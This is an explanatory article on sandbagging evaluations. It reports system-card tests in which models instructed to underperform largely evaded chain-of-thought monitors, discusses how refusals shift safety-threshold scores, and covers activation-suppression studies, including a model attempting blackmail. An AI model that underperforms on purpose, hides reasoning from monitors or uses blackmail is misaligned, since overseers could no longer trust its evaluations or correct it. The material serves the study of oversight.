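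Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate a weaker one may do so by reflex, without understanding that it is underperforming. The password might then start a calculation that otherwise never runs. In that case, Cedar would be more like an agent that doesn't think of the answer than one that conceals it, and a probe that worked on Cedar might not work on a model that deliberately withholds what it knows.

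### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers instructed the model to underperform, or sandbag. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model monitored Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of sandbagged questions it flagged. A question counted as sandbagged if Astra answered it correctly under normal conditions and incorrectly when told to underperform.

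When the instruction also told the models to avoid detection, recall was below 11% for Astra and nearly 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of software tasks, recall for Astra was zero. OpenAI also tested the first layer of its production monitoring system on full transcripts, and that layer missed nearly all the WMDP cases for both models, whatever the instruction. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

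Astra was instructed to underperform in all these tests, so they measure whether monitors would notice, not whether Astra is inclined to underperform on its own. According to the news outlet Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. These tests can neither confirm nor rule that out.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, but the monitors in its sandbagging tests read text.

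Open refusals also lower scores, and OpenAI corrects for them. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. This estimate is deliberately high, since Astra might have answered some of those questions incorrectly, but it shows that how evaluators interpret a poor score can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold.

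Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a check for sandbagging in tests of dangerous abilities. A model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic calls this a lightweight evaluation in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi. *Sandbagging*, a page of notes on Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each of 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10. Of these, 597 came from a version of Mythos Preview trained only to be helpful, which Anthropic used for biology tasks because the ordinary version was more likely to refuse them.

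Using the helpful version reduces open refusals, but the check still depends on signs in the text, and the blue team's transcript analysis found none in Cedar. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that Anthropic's more recent methods can miss reasoning that never appears in the text. It adds that the graders come mostly from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

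The Opus 4.6 card also describes experiments in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being in a test, including during an evaluation of biology knowledge. If a model holds back because it recognises a test, its score should rise when researchers suppress that recognition. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fictional" from its activations. A higher score would be good evidence of concealment if suppressing unrelated representations to the same extent did not also raise it. An unchanged score would be less informative, because a model could underperform for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.
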